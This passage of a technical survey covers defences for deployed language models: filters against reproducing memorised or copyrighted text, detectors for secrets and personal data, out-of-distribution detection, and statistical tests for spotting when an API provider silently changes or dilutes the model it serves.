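BloomScrub had almost no effect on factual accuracy, while MemFree reduced it by two or three points. About 20% of unfiltered answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters, and at most 0.1% did after rewriting. However, 6–11% of rewritten answers still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters. Many of these quotations included long names that the model could not reasonably reword, such as the 62-character name of a church. Allowing refusals removed the remaining quotations but made the answers slightly less relevant. Rewriting also makes the user wait, because the filter needs a complete answer and each rewrite is another call to a model.

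He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine the main model with a small "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. The probability of each token is proportional to:

p_safe^w × p_main^(1−w)

Suppose only two words are possible, and the main model gives the memorised one a probability of 0.98 while the safe model gives it 0.01. With w at 0.5, the combined probability is 0.41. If this happens for ten words in a row, the chance of copying them all falls from 82% to about 0.01%. The method adjusts w at each step to limit how far the output departs from the safe model's predictions.

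He et al. compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the main and safe models. MemFree, using one retrieved passage as its blocklist, reached this level for only one of six pairs of models. For that pair, web searches supported 37% of the claims in MemFree's biographies, compared with 53% when the main and safe models were combined. MemFree's fluency score was 3.2 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the combined models. Combining the models slowed generation by about 10%, while MemFree caused no measurable delay.

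Embeddings can help find paraphrases. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) flagged an answer if its embedding was too similar to that of a protected passage. They set the threshold using pairs of passages from unrelated novels, whose similarities averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.095. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, a threshold of about 0.625 should flag 0.1% of such pairs, but the measured rate was up to 0.4%. A legitimate summary of a protected book could also score highly, so it is better to check a high-scoring answer more closely than to block it on the score alone.

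The team also trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict copying before the model began to write. It detected 87% of the prompts that called for copying and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. In the main test, only one of 200 answers to questions about the plots was too similar to the book, but the classifier had blocked 84% of the questions.

### Passwords, keys and personal details

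An n-gram filter can miss a password because it may have fewer than ten tokens, and an index of frequent n-grams will not contain a key that occurs only once. Scanners for secrets therefore look at the form of a string. Many companies issue keys in a fixed format, which a pattern can recognise. *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for web traffic, has 134 such patterns and 52 rules that also require a related word nearby. It also calculates the entropy of the characters in a string:

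H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. The default threshold is 3.5 bits. Even a random 11-character password can't reach it, because its entropy is at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. A long hexadecimal key has at most 4 bits, because hexadecimal uses only 16 symbols. The ordinary function name "getUserAccountByEmail" has 4.1 bits, so no threshold on entropy alone can flag the key without also flagging the function name. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that entropy checks and generic patterns both caused false alarms.

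A learned classifier can check the strings that a scanner flags. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.985 on 3,000 candidates, half of them real secrets. Precision would be lower in normal use if a smaller share of the candidates were real.

Names and addresses are harder to detect because they consist of ordinary words and numbers. Microsoft's Presidio combines patterns with a small model that recognises names. In *REDACT* (2026), it found only 7% of the most sensitive personal details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio had the best F1 of the systems tested in *PIIBench* (2026), but it was only 0.14 under scoring that required the exact boundaries and type of each detail.

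Small neural detectors need much less computation than those large models. OpenAI's Privacy Filter uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about a twelfth as much arithmetic as a 600-million-parameter perplexity filter. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.587 on 100 synthetic examples. Dates caused 44.5% of its false alarms, and it most often missed foreign addresses. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) uses a more informative test, comparing small detectors on real conversations at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

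| Method | Computation per answer | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact n-gram lookup | A few microseconds per token | Misses copies with small changes |
| Fuzzy matching | Grows with the amount of protected text compared | Misses paraphrases and reordered passages |
| Embedding similarity | One run of a small model and a search | May flag legitimate summaries |
| Learned detector of personal data | One run of a small or large model | Misses unfamiliar formats and flags harmless details |

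Detecting a personal detail, such as an address, does not show that the model memorised it. The user may have supplied it, a company may publish it, or the model may have invented it. An operator can exclude details that appear in the user's prompt and look up the rest in an index of the training data, if one is available. Without that index, the operator has to decide which kinds of detail to block regardless of where they came from.

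## Noticing when inputs or the model itself have changed

An operator may need to recognise a single input that is unlike the data used to build the system, so that the system can decline to answer or ask a person. A different task is testing whether a whole batch of texts has changed, such as this month's prompts or the answers from a supplier who may have replaced the model behind an API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model). A batch test can detect shifts far too small to show in any one text.

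### Why unfamiliar data can have high likelihood

Rejecting inputs to which a model gives low probability can fail completely as a way to detect unfamiliar data, because the model may give unfamiliar data a higher probability than data like its training set. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed this with Glow, an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 bits per colour value and photographs of house numbers scored 2.39, where fewer bits mean higher probability. A filter for low probability would therefore reject familiar photographs before it rejected the house numbers.

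The same thing happened with Glow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of model. It did not happen in reverse. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as one would expect.

A biased coin helps explain the result. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a surprisal of 15 bits. Any particular sequence with ten tails has a surprisal of 47 bits. But there are so many sequences with about ten tails that nearly every run is one of them, while all heads comes up about once in 38,000 runs. A run of 100 heads should make us suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable.

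In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is close to the typical value for familiar data. Their test flags likelihoods that are too high or too low. It detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but it cannot detect foreign data with a typical likelihood.

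### Subtracting the compressed size

Generative models tend to assign high likelihoods to simple images, whatever the images show. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* by smoothing images of random noise in stages until each was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96, so likelihood mostly reflected how simple the image was.

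Their correction compares the trained model M with a general-purpose compressor, M₀. If both models are equally plausible before we see an image x, Bayes' rule gives:

log₂ [ P(M₀ | x) / P(M | x) ] = log₂ p(x | M₀) − log₂ p(x | M)

A compressed length of L(x) bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−L(x), so replacing log₂ p(x | M₀) with −L(x) gives the score:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x | M) − L(x)

A high score means the general-purpose compressor encodes the image well compared with the model of familiar data, so the image is probably foreign. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per colour value under the model and 4.5 under the compressor, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 2.2. The photograph scores −1.0 and the house number +0.2, so the house number correctly ranks as more foreign. The zlib ratio used in membership inference makes a similar correction, using division instead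 of subtraction.

The table shows AUCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10, with a compressor called FLIF.

| Foreign images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
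| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works best when the foreign images are much simpler than the familiar ones. It helps little with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. Both sets also share some kinds of animal or vehicle with CIFAR-10, so not all of their images are foreign.

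Serrà and colleagues also tried a two-sided test that measures how far an image's likelihood is from the average. With Glow, the test had an AUC of 0.845 on house numbers but 0.458 on faces, because the faces had likelihoods fairly close to the average.

The choice of compressor can matter a great deal. With a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the corrected score separated handwritten digits from clothing with an AUC of 0.997 using FLIF, 0.841 using PNG and 0.493 using JPEG 2000. An operator would need examples of foreign data to discover that JPEG 2000 did no better than chance.

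Detectors that learn from labels or from examples of foreign data can do better on hard cases. Serrà and colleagues cite a classifier trained with examples of outliers that reached 0.933 on CIFAR-100, where their own best result in the table is 0.736. Their method, however, needs no labels. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extended the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

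### Changes of style and changes of meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways text can become unfamiliar, through a change of style or setting and through a change of meaning. If a program that judges whether film reviews are positive starts to receive book reviews, the setting has changed, but words such as "best" still mean the same thing. If a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers, the meaning has changed, because the assistant has never learned that category of request.

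They fine-tuned GPT-2 on familiar text and used its perplexity to detect unfamiliar text. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same data and treated low confidence in its answer as a sign of unfamiliar input. The table gives AUCs for some of their 14 pairs of datasets.

| Familiar text | New text | Main change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence | Change in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
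| News on five topics | News on other topics | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 | Not applicable |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Ten other categories | Meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 | Not applicable |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Style | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Style | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Style | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 points |

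Perplexity did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 changes of style and worse on both changes of meaning. Every token counts equally towards perplexity, and most words in a news story would also fit a story on another topic, whereas a classifier's confidence depends mainly on the words that help it choose a label. Neither method worked well on datasets designed to be difficult for classifiers, and repeated phrases lowered the perplexity of some unfamiliar text.

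The last column shows that perplexity is a poor guide to whether a change does harm. Perplexity detected the business reviews almost perfectly, but the film-review classifier was slightly more accurate on them than on film reviews. It detected the change from SNLI to RTE a little less well, even though that change lowered accuracy by 22.6 points.

An operator can train a detector to recognize the new text, but this requires labelled examples, so the change must already have happened. A linear classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.996 on the encyclopedia categories but only 0.720 on the news topics.

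Internal activations can also help detect changes in inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) measures how smoothly a classifier's representation of a text changes from one layer to the next. When the inputs changed from film reviews to Yelp reviews, this method detected the change better than any other in the study, and some of the others did worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the longer Yelp reviews contained more clues and so made the classifier more confident. The method did poorly on a change of meaning, so people who monitor activations still need to know which kind of change matters.

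### Compression distance as a novelty detector

The normalized compression distance gives a novelty score without training a model. The operator keeps a collection of familiar texts, measures the distance from each new text to every text in the collection, and uses the smallest distance as the score. The distance is unreliable for very short and very long prompts.

Comparing a prompt with each of 10,000 familiar texts takes 10,000 compressions. Counting the extra bytes the prompt adds to one combined sample is much quicker. Some compressors, such as zstandard, can build a dictionary from the sample in advance, so each prompt needs only one compression.

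Most of the evidence for this distance comes from sorting texts into known categories. Detecting novelty is harder because, besides finding the nearest category, it requires a threshold for how far from that category a text must be to count as new.

If two texts are similar when one helps compress the other, a better compressor should measure similarity better. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) tested this by turning small language models into compressors. Each method received between 5 and 100 labelled examples per category and classified 100 test texts in each of five trials.

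| Dataset | Size after gzip | Size after language model | Which classified better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.5% | 24.8% | Language model |
| 20News | 59.3% | 20.4% | About equal |
| DBpedia | 82.4% | 24.8% | Gzip |

The language model compressed all three datasets about three times as well as gzip, but classified better on only one of them. Two other language models showed the same pattern on AG News and DBpedia. LZMA, another standard compressor, made the short texts in those two datasets larger but still classified about as well as gzip.

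A better compressor is not always a better measure of similarity. Gzip has no prior knowledge of English, so almost everything it saves on the second of two joined texts comes from strings in the first. A language model can predict much of the second text without the first, so its savings depend less on how similar the two are. Hurwitz and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, suggest another likely reason language models measure similarity poorly, which is that two unrelated texts joined together are unlike anything in their training data. Better compression can still help when the method stays the same. Raising zstandard from level 3 to level 15 improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations, though only by 0.016 on average.

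Some researchers treat compression as a test of understanding, a view the survey traces to Mahoney's 1999 argument that predicting text accurately requires understanding it. The classification results do not refute this view, because a compression distance can fail to use what a model has learned. Comparing OPT's internal representations classified texts far better than the compression distance did, though with GPT-2 the compression distance did better. Compression rate measures how well a model predicts text on average, so an operator cannot tell from it alone whether the model's scores will separate familiar topics from new ones.

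### Testing whether a batch has changed

Pooling many texts helps here for the same reason as in membership inference. Suppose the average surprisal of a service's prompts rises by 0.1 bits per token, and individual prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. With 10,000 prompts in each batch, the rise is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, though it may be too small to matter.

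A two-sample test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The permutation version makes few assumptions about the scores:

1. The operator collects a reference batch and a new batch.
2. A program computes a number that measures the difference between them, such as the difference in average surprisal.
3. The program mixes the two batches, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes the same number again.
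4. It repeats this many times, perhaps 1,000.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one.

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary and the real split should look like a random one. This assumes that the texts are independent. But prompts from the same customer usually resemble each other, so the program should keep each customer's prompts together when it shuffles the labels.

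An average can stay the same while the texts change, for example if half the prompts become more surprising and the other half become less so. A test of the whole distribution can detect such a change.

### Testing the model behind an API

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied a two-sample test to commercial APIs. The reference batch came from the original model's published weights and the new batch from the API. To measure the difference, they compared answers to the same prompt character by character and counted the positions at which they matched. The statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is:

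MMD = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the API) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

If pairs of answers match on average at 30% of positions within the reference batch, 34% within the API batch and 28% between the two, the result is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. If both batches come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to zero.

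The simulations used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The test compared tokens instead of characters, with the false positive rate set at 5%. It had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise numbers to save computation). It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were extracts from Wikipedia, so training on one subject can evidently change a model's answers on another.

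They then tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the original model at both of two common levels of numerical precision. Eleven endpoints failed, and some differed from the original by about as much as a different model would. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it disclosed that it quantized its models.

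### Monitoring for less than a dollar a year

Hundreds of full-length answers per test are too many for hourly monitoring of many services. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the work to a single prompt, the letter "x", and a single token of output. The API returns the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes requests in groups, so the method averages them over several requests and uses a permutation test on:

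S = (1/n) × Σ |average log-probability of token i before − average after|

In a test on 290 altered versions of five open models, with ten requests on each side, the method had an overall AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning, which makes much smaller changes to the weights, was difficult for every method to detect.

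At a false positive rate of 1%, hourly tests of one endpoint would produce about 88 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore raised an alarm when monitoring real services only if the statistic was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a way to detect model changes without them, using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, but small numerical variations make the answer to such a prompt alternate. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which it returns the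 same token every time.

The detector sends five of these prompts three times each. If the two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to one prompt agree with probability 1/4, and this happens on all five prompts with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. Agreement on every prompt is therefore strong evidence of a change. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.

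The annual costs in the table are for hourly monitoring at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

| Method | What the API must return | Requests | Cost | Result on real services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing full answers | Text | About 250 per test | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the original |
| Tracking log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of one token | One an hour | $0.14 a year | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
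| Tied first tokens | One token | 15 per test | $2.20 a year | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

The changes in the last two rows are mostly unconfirmed. Two providers told Chauvin and colleagues that they could not share details of the suspected changes, and two others did not reply. One of the eight later changes matches a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Of the 37 earlier changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

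### When only some requests go to another model

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls it dilution when a provider saves money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Dilution is much harder to detect than complete replacement. Honest providers also differ in their temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties, all of which change the text.

In October 2026 the company TokenRhythm Technologies published a method for this problem, *API-TAIL* (2026). The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and scores each answer from the API with:

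z = Σ (sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √( Σ σᵢ² )

Here sᵢ is the surprisal of token i, Hᵢ is the surprisal that the model expects on average at that point, and σᵢ² is the variance of the surprisal. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 bit and a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. Its total should be about 100 bits, give or take 15, so a total of 160 gives a z of 4. A second answer of the same length, with an expected surprisal of 2 bits per token and a total of 200 bits, has a z of zero. Raw likelihood would rank the second answer as more unusual, even though its total surprisal is exactly what the model expects.

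The method adjusts the temperature until the z scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. It then counts the answers with z scores above 3. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and using the strictest result.

In the four main tests, API-TAIL used 200 requests, about 10% of which went to another model, and detected the substitution between 33% and 100% of the time. Counting answers with high raw surprisal detected it between 0% and 13% of the time. API-TAIL's false positive rate on 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. An adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues detected nothing in the two settings where the company tried it, because a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any honest configuration was too high to detect a 10% substitution. In one setting, however,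 API-TAIL never detected an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform at a 10% share of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

Questions chosen to detect a change of model may work better than ordinary prompts. *KBF* (2026) compares models at the limits of their factual knowledge, and it detected all 155 model substitutions in its main test. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

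### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from one of these tests is evidence that the text or the probabilities have changed, but it does not show why, or whether the system has become less accurate or less safe. On a set of programming problems, the distance that Gao and colleagues measured was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.392). In one change that Chauvin and colleagues found through log-probabilities, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to the tokenizer.

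Some changes cause harm. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, modified system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok three times. After an alarm, an operator should therefore test what matters for the service, such as the model's accuracy on a fixed set of tasks and the share of harmful requests it refuses. If the inputs have changed, people should read a sample of the new ones.

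The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that a model is unchanged when its provider has a reason to hide a change. The provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the original model or replay its old answers. A test of the first token can also miss a change that only makes answers shorter. Varying the prompts and occasionally testing full answers makes such changes harder to hide, but costs more.
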